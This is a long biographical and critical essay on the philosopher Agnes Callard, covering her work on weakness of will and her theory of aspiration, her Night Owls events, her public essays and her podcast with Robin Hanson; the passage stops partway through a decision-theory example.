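# Agnes Callard: University of Chicago philosopher and public essayist

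## Education, academic posts and the book "Aspiration"

Agnes Callard (born in Budapest in 1976) is a Hungarian-American philosopher at the University of Chicago. About half of her academic work concerns ancient Greek philosophy, and the rest concerns contemporary ethics and the theory of rationality and emotion. In *Aspiration: The Agency of Becoming* (2018), she proposed a theory of how people acquire new values. In *Open Socrates: The Case for a Philosophical Life* (2025), she defends living as Socrates did, by questioning other people and being questioned in turn. Outside the university, she writes essays for newspapers and magazines, takes a leading part in Night Owls, a series of late-night public discussions in Chicago, and hosts the podcast *Minds Almost Meeting* with the economist Robin Hanson.

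### Education and posts

Callard discovered philosophy through high-school debating, which she loved although she usually lost. She told Day, Hickey and colleagues in *A Conversation with Agnes Callard* (2022) that she noticed some debaters quoting philosophers, so she went to a bookshop and bought one book by each philosopher on the shelf. She liked them all and decided that Immanuel Kant had completed philosophy. She entered the University of Chicago intending to major in physics, switched to Greek and Latin, and received her BA in 1997. According to Carrasquilla's *Life with Untimely Questions* (2025), her degree was in a programme called Fundamentals: Issues and Texts.

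She then studied classics as a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, and took an MA in 2000. By her last year in the program, she was reading so much Kant and Freud that her teachers kindly told her a classicist could not study either. She spent a year at Princeton to see whether she liked philosophy, and took a class on time travel with the metaphysician David Lewis. She then returned to Berkeley, where Samuel Scheffler supervised her doctorate. She finished in 2008, after ten years of graduate school, with the dissertation "An Incomparabilist Account of Akrasia".

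The University of Chicago appointed her assistant professor in June 2008 and associate professor in July 2017, according to her curriculum vitae, *Agnes Callard*. The university's webpages conflict on her current rank. Her philosophy department page, *Agnes Callard*, lists her as an associate professor and adds that she directed undergraduate studies in 2025–26. Her entry in the arts and humanities division's 2026 directory, also titled *Agnes Callard*, has "Professor" in the heading but "Associate Professor" in the biography. The heading may reflect a recent promotion or be a mistake.

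Callard won the University of Chicago's Quantrell Award for undergraduate teaching in 2017 and a Guggenheim Fellowship in 2019. In 2020 she and the Yale philosopher L. A. Paul shared the Lebowitz Prize, given by the American Philosophical Association and the honour society Phi Beta Kappa. *Aspiration* argues against Paul's account of life-changing choices.

### Weakness of will

Akrasia, the Greek word in the dissertation's title, means weakness of will: acting against one's own judgment of what is best. A dieter, for example, eats a cookie while judging that she shouldn't. Socrates, as Plato portrays him in the *Protagoras*, denies that anyone ever does this, though most people would say they do it all the time. He argues that near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, much as near objects do, so the dieter who reaches for the cookie lacks knowledge of its true value at that moment. As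 Lightbody (2023) summarises the position in *On Becoming Fearful Quickly*, the desire would lose its force if she valued the cookie correctly.

The denial of akrasia is part of Socratic intellectualism, the doctrine that everyone does what they believe is best, so wrongdoing comes from ignorance rather than weakness. Callard teaches a course on this doctrine. Her course description includes the related, odd-sounding theses that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it, that only good people do wrong voluntarily, and that courage and moderation are wisdom. It leaves open whether everyone desires the good or only what they believe to be good.

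Her paper *Everyone Desires the Good* (2017) answers that question from passages in Plato's *Meno* and *Gorgias*. Callard takes each of the two readings, which scholars usually treat as rivals, to state a necessary but not sufficient condition on desire: to desire a thing, a person must think it good, and it must also be good. People therefore desire only some of the things they think they desire. A man who believes he wants to be a tyrant does not want it if tyranny would be bad for him. Telling him so gives him a reason to find out what he does want, and Callard thinks this is what Socrates was doing.

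Two earlier papers deal with the *Protagoras* itself. In "Ignorance and Akrasia-Denial in the Protagoras" (2014) she interprets the akratic's ignorance as a failure of self-knowledge, since the person who gives in does not know that she is ignorant. "Akratics as Hedonists" (2016) concerns the passage just before Socrates' main argument. There he gets ordinary people, who say that pleasure sometimes overcomes them, to admit that they have no measure of good and bad except pleasure and pain.

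In her own work on akrasia (acting against one's better judgment), Callard disagreed with Socrates that it never happens, though she later defended his intellectualism as a way to live. She thought that philosophers had explained akrasia badly. The usual explanation is that a dieter who eats a cookie acts on a reason (the cookie is tasty), but not on her best reason (her health). In "The Weaker Reason" (2015), Callard objected that this counts taste twice. The dieter has already weighed taste against health and found that health matters more, so she cannot then act on taste as though she had never weighed it. If the dieter acts for a reason at all, it has to be one that her deliberation could not take into account.

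Callard's dissertation tried to explain what could divide a mind that deeply. She recalled in Miller's Book Review's *Philosophy Not Working for You?* (2025) that when she took her answer onto the job market, some of the best philosophers in the country refuted it. In the process, she realised that her real subject had been something else. The only divisions that seemed deep enough were those between a person and her own past and future selves.

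### How a person learns to value something

Callard's leading example is a college student who signs up for a music class because she wants to come to love classical music. Hartman (2019), in his review *Aspiration*, calls the student Gina. Gina does not love the music yet, but she has caught something in it once or twice, enough to be dissatisfied with how little she usually hears. Some years later she does love it, and the question is how she got there.

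In an interview with Richard Marshall for the online magazine 3:AM, Callard argued that Gina learned to love music. She calls this kind of learning aspiration, the extended, rational process by which a person comes to hold a new value for its own sake. Most of it is humdrum. Gina takes classes, finds people to imitate, and repeats exercises before she knows what getting them right would be. She also pretends, even to herself, to enjoy things she does not yet enjoy. Callard considered two other explanations. The first is that teachers, friends and accidents gave Gina her love of music, but that would leave her no part in forming what matters most about her, and it fits badly with how much work the change took. The second is that Gina decided to love music, but when she signed up she did not grasp what was good about it, and by the time she did, the change was over.

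Other students in the room may work just as hard without aspiring. One wants to be a rich and famous conductor and knows exactly what he expects to get out of it. Callard calls this ambition, the pursuit of a large goal whose value the person already grasps. Another is training himself to like slow movements because they lower his blood pressure. This is self-cultivation, because he is changing his tastes to serve a value he already has, his health. (Callard's own example is a person who joins a gym for health and hopes to end up liking exercise.) A young person who goes to Europe to "find herself" is not an aspirant either, unless she is trying to find something more specific. Callard grants that her use of "ambition" is partly a stipulation, and that people can move between ambition and aspiration. The would-be conductor, for example, may begin to aspire when he discovers that he had no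 idea what conducting was about.

She also thinks the distinction matters for universities. Teachers who instill their own preferences in students treat them as children, while those who ask students what they want from their education treat them as customers, who arrive with desires to satisfy. If students are aspirants, they have come to acquire desires, and they can be in charge of the search without being able to say what they are looking for.

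### Proleptic reasons

If Gina's effort is rational, she must have a reason for it, but that reason is hard to state. On the ordinary view of rational action, which John Schwenkler sketches in *Aspiration* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2020), an agent deliberates by working out what follows from the beliefs and desires she already has. By that standard Gina is making a mistake because, as Hartman points out, a psychology course would satisfy her present desires much better.

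Callard's solution is the proleptic reason, a reason to act that rests on a value the person does not yet fully grasp and is trying to learn. Its near face appeals to what Gina already wants, such as a good grade or seeming cultured. Its far face is the value of music as she will later understand it. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, collects the passages in which Callard distinguishes Gina from a classmate who cares only about the grade. The classmate would accept an A that came without any gain in appreciation, but Gina would refuse it. Gina is not yet a music lover either, because she promises herself chocolate for getting through the symphony, which a music lover would not need.

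Callard argues that these are two faces of one reason, and that adding two separate reasons together would not give the same result. It would be strange for a person who loved music and also wanted a good grade to take a music appreciation class, since she would already be a music lover. Gina is embarrassed that grades move her at all.

Callard argues that Gina's effort to love music is not fully explained by a desire to love it. A desire explains why someone tries to satisfy it, but not why she tries to deepen it or replace it with a better one. Callard compares the mistake to describing a moving arrow as a dense series of positions, which gets every position right but leaves out the motion. Similarly, a list of what Gina wants at each moment leaves out that she is moving toward something.

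### The contrast with L. A. Paul

Paul had reached a different conclusion about similar cases. DemystifySci's *become your future self* retells her best-known one, an offer to become a vampire. Nobody can know what being a vampire is like without becoming one, and becoming one also changes a person's preferences. So a person trying to choose has no basis for estimating how good each outcome would be. Paul thinks that having a child is like this. She suggests that people can choose or decline such experiences for the sake of finding out what they are like and who they will become.

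Callard agrees that decision theory cannot handle these changes, and attributes this to the focus on a single moment of choice. In her account, people become parents gradually. They spend time with other people's children, imagine, read and hesitate, and are well along by the moment she calls "let's go for it". Gina also enrols in the middle of her story.

Callard and Paul disagree most sharply about people who want children and cannot have them. On Paul's account, their grief is not rational, since they cannot know the value of what they have missed. Callard holds that they had begun to learn what being a parent is worth, and that they have lost their place in that process. Her description of their loss seems much truer. Her theory fits Paul's vampire example less well, because nobody can get a partial sense of a vampire's life before becoming one. The theory of aspiration works where people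 can come to grasp a value by degrees, and some of Paul's cases may not allow that.

### Intrinsic conflict

Callard uses the term "intrinsic conflict" for cases where a person sees the world from two evaluative points of view and cannot weigh the reasons from both together, because she has no third point of view from which to do so. For example, Gina is choosing between listening to a symphony and watching television on a weeknight. The symphony is plainly worth more from the point of view she is trying to reach, but it is an hour of tedium from the one she has had until now.

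Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher of the will, had proposed that people settle inner conflicts by endorsing one of their desires. Callard answers that endorsing a desire need not make it stronger. Gina can wholeheartedly endorse her desire for the symphony and still want the television just as much. Callard argues that the conflict weakens through months of aspiring, until the old point of view loses its influence.

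Callard also explains akrasia this way. When Gina turns on the television against her own judgment, she acts on a reason from the point of view that her deliberation left out, so she hasn't counted any reason twice. Callard thinks the neglected point of view is usually one from childhood, in which immediate pleasure matters most. Everyone has had this point of view, and some have moved beyond it through aspiration more successfully than others.

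Wolfson (2024), in the long and hostile commentary *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that this part of the book doesn't explain how Gina comes to side with the symphony in the first place. Callard concedes in her conclusion that she has not explained how people get their orientation in such a conflict. Wolfson seems right to reply that she had promised to show that aspiration resolves intrinsic conflict, and that without this explanation she has shown only that other theories do not.

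### Strawson's dilemma and responsibility for the self

Galen Strawson, a British philosopher, argues that people could be truly responsible for what they do only if they were responsible for what they are, and that nobody can be. Callard takes from his work a dilemma about creating one's own values. Applied to Gina, it runs:

1. If Gina gives herself a new value, she must do it from the values she already has.
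2. The new value either follows from the old ones or does not.
3. If it follows, she has only worked out what she was already committed to, and nothing has really changed.
4. If it does not follow, because it contradicts the old values or comes at a tangent to them, then nothing in her accounts for it. It is an accident, and the change is not her own doing.
5. So Gina cannot give herself a new value.

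Callard answers that the two options leave out the case that matters. Gina has a partial, inadequate grasp of the value of music. It is too weak for a love of music to follow from what she already cares about, but it is enough to guide her while she is still learning that value. The person she is becoming therefore partly explains what she does now. Hartman, who criticises much else, agrees with Callard that Strawson's choice is a false one.

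Callard argues that everyone is partly responsible for who they are, and she uses aspiration to explain how. People deserve praise for a trait to the extent that they acquired it through aspiration. If two children come to love the same piece of music, but only one had a musical family and plenty of leisure, the child without them is probably more responsible for loving it. Callard holds that nobody can aspire to a bad value, because aspiring is a kind of learning and nobody can learn what is not so. A would-be gangster is merely ambitious for money and power. People are instead to blame for bad values when they culpably failed to aspire out of them, though an impoverished or abusive upbringing can excuse the failure.

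### Objections

Hartman raises three objections to the account of responsibility. One is that people are normally responsible for an outcome only if they could have foreseen it, and aspirants by definition cannot see clearly where they are going. Callard told Marshall that she takes no stand on how responsibility for actions relates to responsibility for the self, but Hartman argues that she needs to. Still, Gina foresees that she may become a music lover, even if she could not say what that is like, and this may be enough foresight for responsibility.

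He also observes that, on Callard's account, aspiration begins before the aspirant has any control over it, when somebody first puts her in touch with the value. If aspiring is sufficient for responsibility, Gina is slightly responsible for something she did not do. This problem looks fixable, unlike the one raised by his remaining objection. Someone who already values honesty, and so makes a plan to become more honest and carries it out, is about as clear a case of responsibility for oneself as there could be. But this is self-cultivation rather than aspiration. Since Callard makes aspiration necessary for responsibility, she has to deny that this person deserves credit for her honesty.

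Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, is troubled by the gangster case and suspects Callard of moralising the idea of a good. Thomason's counterexample is the band Motörhead, whose singer announced in 1975 that they would be "the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world". The band worked at this, and there was something to get right, but it is hard to say what was good about it in terms a moralist would accept. Thomason also doubts that anyone can reliably tell trying from pretending. Some weeks into yoga, neither a person nor her friends may know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself that she does. Callard had separated trying from pretending in the book, but by 2025 she was putting it more loosely, telling Miller's Book Review that no aspiration is fully authentic and that all aspirants are in some way "pretentious". This concedes Thomason's observation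 but doesn't explain how an aspirant would find out that she had only been pretending.

In March 2021 the journal *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* published a symposium on the book. The critics included Paul (2021), in *Aspiring to be rational*, and Kraut (2021), in *Critique of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, and Callard contributed a summary and a response. Katsafanas doubts that there is any puzzle to solve. He once hated running and made himself love it. At the start he had modest reasons to run, since it cleared his head and got him outdoors. As he grew fitter, running became less unpleasant, he noticed new things to enjoy, and the balance of reasons shifted. He argues that running was rational at every moment, for ordinary reasons, and asks why Gina should be different.

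Callard's arrow is a reply of sorts, since she thinks the description "rational at every moment" leaves out the movement. A plainer reply is that Katsafanas began with things he already valued, so his early running looks like self-cultivation by Callard's definitions.

Katsafanas's other arguments are harder to dismiss. Reasons often combine without simply adding up. A good athlete wants both to win and to face opponents who might beat him, and we can explain this without a special two-faced reason. If Gina's reason is special, then, it must be because she doesn't fully understand what she is after. But people seldom fully understand their goals, and standard theories of action already allow for that. Gina can say that music seems valuable to her, that people she respects love it, and that she wants to understand why. Katsafanas considers this a perfectly good reason of the familiar kind.

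Wolfson raises a related objection. Callard says that the aspirant partly grasps the value, yet when she explains the aspirant's reasons she treats that grasp as a placeholder for later knowledge. If Gina already hears something in the music and wants more of it, that is why she takes the class, and proleptic reasons add little to the explanation. Wolfson complains that Callard's student never seems to want to listen to any music. The complaint is unfair to a theory about acquiring desires, but it exposes a difficulty. Callard has not said how strong Gina's grasp is. For her theory to work, it must be strong enough to guide Gina, or Strawson's objection succeeds, and weak enough that ordinary reasons cannot explain what she does, or Katsafanas's objection succeeds.

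The philosopher Kate Manne raised a later objection, after *The New Yorker* profiled Callard in 2023. According to The Point, a Chicago magazine that publishes Callard's essays, Manne faulted her for championing aspiration without accounting for the harmful things that go by the same name. By Callard's definition, those things are not aspiration because they do not lead to anything of real value, though she allows that the friends an aspirant depends on can lead her into corruption instead. But someone being drawn into a cult also has a dim sense of a good she cannot yet put into words, and admires people who seem to have it, so at that stage the definition cannot help her tell whether she is aspiring.

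## Night Owls and the public essays, from 2017

At about the time she finished *Aspiration*, Callard began doing public philosophy, meaning philosophy written or performed for people outside the academic profession. She started the Night Owls discussions in 2017 and published her first essay in *The New York Times* in January 2018.

### How Night Owls works

When Callard became director of undergraduate studies in 2017, she noticed that most of the philosophy department's events for students were administrative. They helped students enter the major, write a thesis or prepare for graduate school, but nobody did philosophy at them. A conversation with a friend who teaches at St. John's College gave her the idea of a late-night discussion. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Philosophy by night*, one colleague warned her the plan was "pretty weird", and another told her even ten people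 would be a success. She booked a basement room and brought cookies for about 30. More than 100 people came to discuss "Is Philosophy a Blood Sport?", and some sat under the tables.

Callard runs the series with William Weaver, the department's administrator. A session on campus usually starts at nine in the evening. She and a guest talk for about an hour and then take questions, often until midnight, with a break for cookies and hot chocolate. When The Point advertised a session in January 2023, it listed the end time as "???". That session was free, open to the public and streamed online, though most people who attend the series are students.

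The student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon, reported in 2019 that Callard wanted the evenings to feel like what students imagine philosophy to be before they take a class in it. In 2024 she told the paper that academics are only supposed to talk about subjects they are experts in, but that Night Owls lets her be a novice and question someone who knows more.

### Guests and topics

The best-attended session of the early years took place in November 2018, when Callard and her former husband Ben Callard, a lecturer in the same department, discussed the philosophy of divorce. About 300 students came, and the organisers had to turn away roughly a third. According to the Chicago Maroon, the speakers seldom mentioned their own marriage, and then only to illustrate a principle. They asked whether divorce is metaphysically possible, what people commit to when they marry, and whether a marriage that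 ends has failed. Ben Callard admitted that defining marriage was much harder than he had expected.

An audience member proposed five-year marriage contracts with periodic reviews. The speakers replied that marriage is a lifelong commitment, that committing fully has value, and that people can judge a marriage by what it contained instead of how long it lasted. Judging it by happiness is harder, because a divorced person can't compare their life with the one they would have had if the marriage had continued. Agnes Callard compared marriage to philosophy, which also sets people up for failure, since each generation asks the same questions again. She said Socrates thought it was fine to keep attempting the impossible because the soul is immortal.

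In January 2019 the guest was Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, for "Philosophy vs. Economics: The Battle for Your Soul". A polar vortex had closed the university for more than a day, but Cowen had already landed, so Callard went ahead. More than 200 people walked through the snow to hear them argue about questions such as whether to put a price on human life. A student of both subjects asked which was better, and the speakers did not agree. Later that year Callard and the Georgetown philosopher Quill Kukla (then Rebecca Kukla) discussed what goes wrong when people treat sex as a market exchange that creates obligations. Kukla suggested that others could learn from communities in which partners settle consent and safe words beforehand.

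The pandemic moved the series online, and in April 2020 Callard went from holding one or two sessions a quarter to holding one a week. More than 600 people registered for the first of these, in which she and Patrick Jagoda, a Chicago scholar of video games, discussed whether life online is community or isolation. According to Wang in *How Do We Live Online?*, people joined from Ireland, Germany and Australia, typed in questions and voted on one another's. They also talked among themselves in the chat, which sometimes distracted Callard from Jagoda, but she thought it worth missing a few of his words to see what people were thinking. A year later, according to Sonoma State University (2021), she and Hollis Robbins, a dean there, discussed what Frederick Douglass, W. E. B. Du Bois, Zora Neale Hurston and the Black sonnet tradition have added to the texts that American universities teach.

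The economist Chris Blattman and the journalist Ezra Klein have also been guests. Klein came in February 2022 to discuss American politics, and he and Callard disagreed about the role of evidence in political arguments. Callard suggested that people want some debates to go on forever because the debates sort them into camps, so they cannot let the outcome depend on anything empirical. Klein thought that people constantly turn debates into empirical ones because those feel safer. In his example, reported by the Chicago Maroon, people argue about immigration and jobs when they really differ in how comfortable they are with foreigners moving in. The two positions are compatible, since arguing over data that would change nobody's mind is one way to keep a debate going.

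Polarisation came up again in February 2024 with Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argues that it can result from people responding rationally to ambiguous evidence. Someone who reads two conflicting studies looks harder for flaws in the one she disagrees with, so she is more likely to find some and ends up more confident than before. Callard asked how this differed from Socrates' view that true beliefs are a gift from god, so that people who lack them deserve sympathy. Dorst agreed that they deserve sympathy but thought it incoherent to hold that no beliefs are rational.

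The guest in January 2023 was Becca Rothfeld, an editor at The Point, whom Callard invited to discuss an essay Rothfeld had published arguing that writers shouldn't talk.

Callard's curriculum vitae, which runs into the 2025–26 academic year, lists Night Owls as continuing, but it is unclear whether the Chicago series held any sessions in 2026. Two other American universities have copied it. Mark Hopwood, a philosopher whose doctoral committee at Chicago had included Callard, founded the series at Sewanee. He got the idea from Chicago, according to *Sewanee Night Owls* (Sanders 2023). The political theorist Jonny Thakkar hosts the other series, at Swarthmore College. It was still meeting in April 2026, according to the college's *Night Owls* page.

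### The essays and where they appeared

Callard's first essay for *The New York Times*, "Can We Learn to Believe in God?", came out on 8 January 2018. Her curriculum vitae dates it a year too early. A reader's annotated bibliography, *Public Philosopher Agnes Callard*, lists 61 essays up to September 2025, including ten in the *Times* and 26 in *The Point*, where she had a regular column from 2019 to 2021. She first wrote for *The New Yorker* in April 2020, on what the humanities do in a crisis, and for *Harper's* in September 2021.

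Many of the essays begin with something in the news or her own life and use it to draw a distinction. "What Does It Mean to 'Speak as a Woman'?" (2018) distinguishes having information others lack from having a say in how a matter is handled. "Is Plagiarism Wrong?" (2019) asks whether universities have mistaken a convention for a moral rule. In "I Don't Want You to 'Believe' Me. I Want You to Listen." (2020), she argues that people who have been hurt need a listener more than they need affirmation. "What We Believe About Skepticism" (2021) argues that people cannot easily find their own mistakes and so need someone else to find them, a point that later became central to her defence of Socrates.

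### Petitions and Aristotle

"Why Philosophers Shouldn't Sign Petitions" (*The New York Times*, 13 August 2019) is about philosophers who use open letters to settle disputes within their profession. Callard argues that a petition may contain a good argument, but the argument would be just as good with one signature. The other names add only the weight of numbers and reputation, and philosophers are supposed to persuade people with reasons. She does not object to philosophers taking part in politics, only to bringing political methods into philosophy.

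A weakness of this argument is that the number of signatures is sometimes the information a reader needs. A dean deciding whether to discipline a lecturer may want to know how many people in the field would object, which she couldn't learn from an argument. Signing together can also protect people who would be afraid to speak alone. Callard's case is strongest against petitions that present the number of philosophers who believe something as a reason to believe it.

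A year later, in "Should We Cancel Aristotle?" (*The New York Times*, 21 July 2020), she applied a similar contrast to speech in general. Aristotle defended slavery and thought women inferior to men. Callard does not try to excuse him or to treat these views as slips. In her reading they fit the rest of his ethics, because he thought that people acquire their worth by becoming virtuous, and that some people cannot. She argues that we should read him anyway, in three steps:

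1. People can take speech literally, as a claim to be tested by argument and evidence, or as messaging, a move in a struggle between sides.
2. It makes sense to silence an opponent's messaging, but the way to deal with a false claim that someone makes literally is to show that it is false.
3. Aristotle is not on any side in present disputes, so readers can take him literally. If they do, they have to work out why they believe that people are equal.

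Callard thinks "cancel culture" grows out of the habit of hearing everything as messaging. But the same words can be both a literal claim and messaging. Aristotle may have meant his defence of slavery as a plain claim about nature, yet American slaveholders used it to justify slavery. Whether a sentence works as messaging depends partly on who repeats it and when, which the speaker cannot control. The distinction is a good guide to reading Aristotle in a classroom, but it helps less with living speakers, who usually belong to a side and are the subject of most arguments about cancelling.

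### Status

Aristotle's view that people have to earn their worth also matters in "Who Wants to Play the Status Game?" (The Point, 16 January 2020). Callard says that when strangers meet, they begin by looking for something in common. Many then play one of two further games, though most people would deny playing either. In the Importance Game, people hint at their achievements, money or connections. In the Leveling Game, they share troubles and complaints, which puts them on an equal footing.

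She then asks why anyone plays these games, and traces them to an unsolved problem in moral philosophy. People want everyone to have worth simply by being human, but they also want people to strive for excellence, as though worth had to be won. In each game, players act on one of these ideas and neglect the other.

The conflict may be smaller than Callard thinks. In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished between two kinds of respect, one owed to every person and the other earned by doing something well. A teacher can give an essay a low mark without thinking less of the student as a human being. This seems to resolve the conflict in theory, but Callard could reply that people at parties don't keep the two kinds of respect apart. Someone who has just lost a job often feels that he matters less, and explaining the distinction to him would probably not help.

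### Anger

"The Philosophy of Anger" (*Boston Review*, 16 April 2020) has the most developed argument of these essays, and part of it goes back to her 2017 academic article "The Reason to be Angry Forever". Callard sees two main traditions in thinking about anger. Philosophers influenced by the Stoics, the ancient school that prized freedom from passion, want to get rid of it. Others, influenced by David Hume and Adam Smith, think people need it to notice and resist injustice. Both sides tend to assume that a pure response to wrongdoing can be separated from grudges and the desire for revenge. Callard gives two arguments that they can't be separated.

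The argument for grudges starts from the reason for anger. If a friend betrays you, you are angry because of the betrayal. The friend may apologise, make amends and promise never to do it again, but the betrayal still happened. If that was a reason for anger then, it still is, so you will always have a reason to be angry.

In the argument for revenge, the friend has treated what is bad for you as good for him. When you take revenge, you hold him responsible by applying his own principle to him and treating what is bad for him as good for you. Wanting revenge is then part of taking the wrong seriously.

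Callard concludes that responding to injustice as it deserves makes people worse, so victims are not as innocent as everyone would like. She does not conclude that people should take revenge. She notes that Friedrich Nietzsche, Michel Foucault and René Girard had also connected morality with violence.

*Boston Review* printed the essay with replies from other writers. The essay and replies also appear in *On Anger* (2020), which Callard edited. In "Accountability Without Vengeance", the philosopher Rachel Achs challenges the second argument. She argues that people can insist that a wrongdoer answer for what he did without wanting him to suffer, and that they often do, as when they demand an explanation and an apology. In her answer to her critics, "The Wound Is Real", Callard maintains that injustice morally damages its victims.

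Achs's objection looks right, since Callard has shown at most that revenge is one way of holding people to account. The argument for grudges is harder to answer, but it seems to apply equally to grief. A death is as permanent as a betrayal, yet few people think a widow has as much reason to grieve after forty years as on the first day. If reasons for grief can weaken while the facts stay the same, perhaps reasons for anger can too. Callard would need to explain why anger is different or accept that grief should also last for ever.

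### Travel and the humanities

In "The Case Against Travel" (*The New Yorker*, 24 June 2023), Callard criticises tourism, by which she means visiting a place for the sake of being changed by it. She does not object to going abroad to work, study or see family. Tourists, she argues, go to see things they don't care about at home and have no way of judging. She once visited a falcon hospital in Abu Dhabi, though she had no interest in falcons before or after the visit. Travellers say that their trips changed them, so she suggests checking whether friends seem any different when they come back from a holiday. She thinks people travel partly because a trip breaks up the years ahead and hides the fact that they lead to death.

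Many readers replied that travel had changed them, or that they simply enjoyed it and had never expected it to change them. The second reply is better, because a holiday needs no more justification than a good dinner. Callard's own theory of aspiration also raises a difficulty, since a tourist visiting a gallery for the first time may be in the same position as Gina when she signed up for her music class. Callard can answer that Gina stays for months and the tourist leaves after an hour. That is true of most tourists, but some go home and start reading about painting, and their interest in it began with the trip.

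In "I Teach the Humanities, and I Still Don't Know What Their Value Is", published in *The New York Times* on 2 December 2023, Callard distrusts the usual defences of the humanities, which say that they produce better citizens or clearer thinkers. In her view, the humanities exist to keep asking questions such as what they are good for, and a teacher who defends them stops inquiring because she has to act as though she already knew the answer. She thinks teachers would do better to invite people in and let them see the work.

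This is a fair description of good teaching, but it does little to help a university that has to decide which department to close. The administrators will choose based on some view of what each subject is worth, and if the philosophers don't offer one, they will use someone else's. A teacher could also give her best current answer and remain willing to change it, as Callard expects people to do in any other philosophical discussion.

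### What public philosophy is for

In her first piece for The Point, "Is Public Philosophy Good?" (13 February 2019), Callard had asked the same kind of question about her work outside the university. Three weeks later Nancy McHugh, Evelyn Brister, Ian Olasov and Todd Franklin replied on the American Philosophical Association's blog with "Public Philosophy Is Good—for Philosophy and for the Public".

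Discussing Night Owls in 2019, Callard said she wanted philosophy to speak to the outside world and to lead people to it. The events also let her ask questions that a specialist could not ask in public. What the audience gains is harder to establish. She told the University of Chicago Magazine that students arrive with questions that never fitted into any of their classes and demand that she answer them. The large crowds show that many people have such questions, but attendance is poor evidence that the events improve anyone's thinking.

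## The podcast with Robin Hanson

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who writes about prediction markets (in which people bet on future events), the far future and the hidden motives behind ordinary behaviour. Since 2021 he and Callard have recorded their conversations for a podcast, *Minds Almost Meeting*, on which they have argued more than once about whether people can change their values.

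### How it began and how it works

Callard had talked with economists in public before. Cowen (2018), in *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything*, asked her whether philosophy must rely on refutation and how people get themselves to care about new things. In January 2019, she debated him at Night Owls and took part in a symposium at the online magazine Cato Unbound. It is unclear whether any of this led her to Hanson. In a joint interview with Bram and Applied Divinity Studies, *Agnes Callard and Robin Hanson on the secrets of communication*, she said she and Hanson were "pretty much strangers" when they started the podcast.

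Hanson explained his reasons for doing the podcast in the blog post that announced it, *Minds Almost Meeting*. He wrote that other people travel to see mountains and buildings, but he wants to see different people and talk to them long enough to understand how they think. He had worked in eleven fields, from engineering to astrophysics, but felt that he had still met few kinds of mind.

The post came out with the first ten episodes, on honesty, plagiarism, future generations, paternalism, punishment, "Pink and Purple", aspiration, prediction markets, hidden motives and "Distant Signals". Callard opened the episode *Future Generations* with a puzzle from Samuel Scheffler, her doctoral supervisor, in which people learn that nobody will ever become pregnant again, as in the film *Children of Men*. Callard and Hanson's podcast, *Minds Almost Meeting* (2021), had reached 107 episodes by 1 February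 2026, and its Apple page still listed 107 in June.

Most episodes have no guest, and neither host works through a list of questions. Hanson dislikes the usual podcast interview, in which the host reads out a question, waits politely for the answer and moves on to the next. In Callard and Hanson's *Meta*, Callard replied that their podcast also has an interviewer, since she asks most of the questions, though she doesn't prepare them. She distinguished conversation from banter, in which people laugh a lot and try to get along until the time is up. In a conversation, they are trying to figure something out and can run out of time before they do.

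The one-hour limit also helps, as she explained in Callard and Hanson's *The Intellectual vs. The Social*. She had noticed that philosophers argue eagerly in the question period after a lecture and then avoid philosophy at dinner. She guessed that intellectual argument is stressful, and that people can bear it better when they have a fixed topic and know that someone will cut them off, as they do on a podcast. Off the air, she says, she changes the subject far more often.

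### Formal systems and simple arguments

Hanson writes in his post that he is a futurist and Callard is a classicist. He says he explains what people do by what shaped them in the past, while she explains it by what they aspire to become. Before talking to her, he had not realised how much he relied on large formal systems, such as calculus, game theory, decision theory and economics. When he meets a new question, he tries to match it to one of these.

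Hanson grants that the systems rest on assumptions that may be wrong. But he argues that many people have used them on many problems and removed a lot of the contradictions, so an answer that fits one of them is more likely to be coherent. Philosophers like Callard use little beyond simple logic. More people can follow their arguments, but Hanson expects those arguments to contain many hidden incoherences, and he thinks this is part of why philosophers disagree so often and at such length. He agrees with Cowen that the long chains of argument and reply are a sign of a problem, though he is glad that some intellectuals work this way.

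This is a good argument for trying the formal system first. It is weaker when the dispute is about one of the system's assumptions, because years of consistent use cannot show that an assumption is true. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent's values stay the same, an assumption Callard rejects in her theory of aspiration.

The hosts also disagree about whether disagreement helps people form accurate beliefs. Hanson told Bram and Applied Divinity Studies that people who want accurate beliefs should give much more weight to what others think, and that "we disagree too much for accuracy's sake". Callard could not see how other people would help her get more accurate beliefs unless they disagreed with her. Hanson answered that a person can usefully challenge a view without holding a different one.

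Callard and Hanson seem to be talking about different stages of an inquiry. Callard needs someone to object before she can find her mistake, and Hanson asks what two people should believe once they have heard each other out. Hanson is right that a friend can play devil's advocate, but someone who really holds the opposite view has usually spent longer looking for reasons to support it and will be harder to satisfy with a bad reply.

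### Paris, mushrooms and geometry

Uri Bram, one of the two interviewers, remembered a long conversation about Paris in which he couldn't tell whether the hosts were making progress or even discussing the same thing. This was probably the episode *Aspiration*, in which Callard tried to explain her theory to Hanson, who found it foreign. Hanson said that before he read parts of her book, it had never occurred to him that people might want to change their values. He thought people choose a career or a spouse for reasons they already have, and then discover the details.

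Hanson proposed Paris as a test because a city has plenty of detail. Suppose he goes there wanting to like it, as everyone else does. He finds the river beautiful, the buildings grey (he prefers Budapest, where they are yellow), the streets calm at night and the lamps nicely spaced. The test is to say exactly what has changed in his values.

Callard agreed that nothing has, if he had always liked quiet streets and well-spaced lamps, but said it would be different if he had always hated cities and walking at night and Paris had taught him that he could love both. Hanson thought this sounded like trying a new food. A man who is sure he dislikes mushrooms enjoys a lasagna with a few in it, then a mushroom sauce, and finally a plate of only mushrooms. He has to admit that he likes them, and that he would have liked them twelve years earlier if he had tried them.

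Hanson then put the point in terms of decision theory. An agent considers a set of possible states of the world, each with a fixed value for her, and learning rules some of them out. Suppose that a week in Paris is worth 10 to someone who loves Paris and 2 to someone who doesn't, and that Hanson thinks he is equally likely to be either. The trip's expected value is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. After one good evening he rules out the second state, and the expected value rises to 10. He wants to be in Paris more than he did before, but only because he has learned about his values, since the value of each state hasn't changed.

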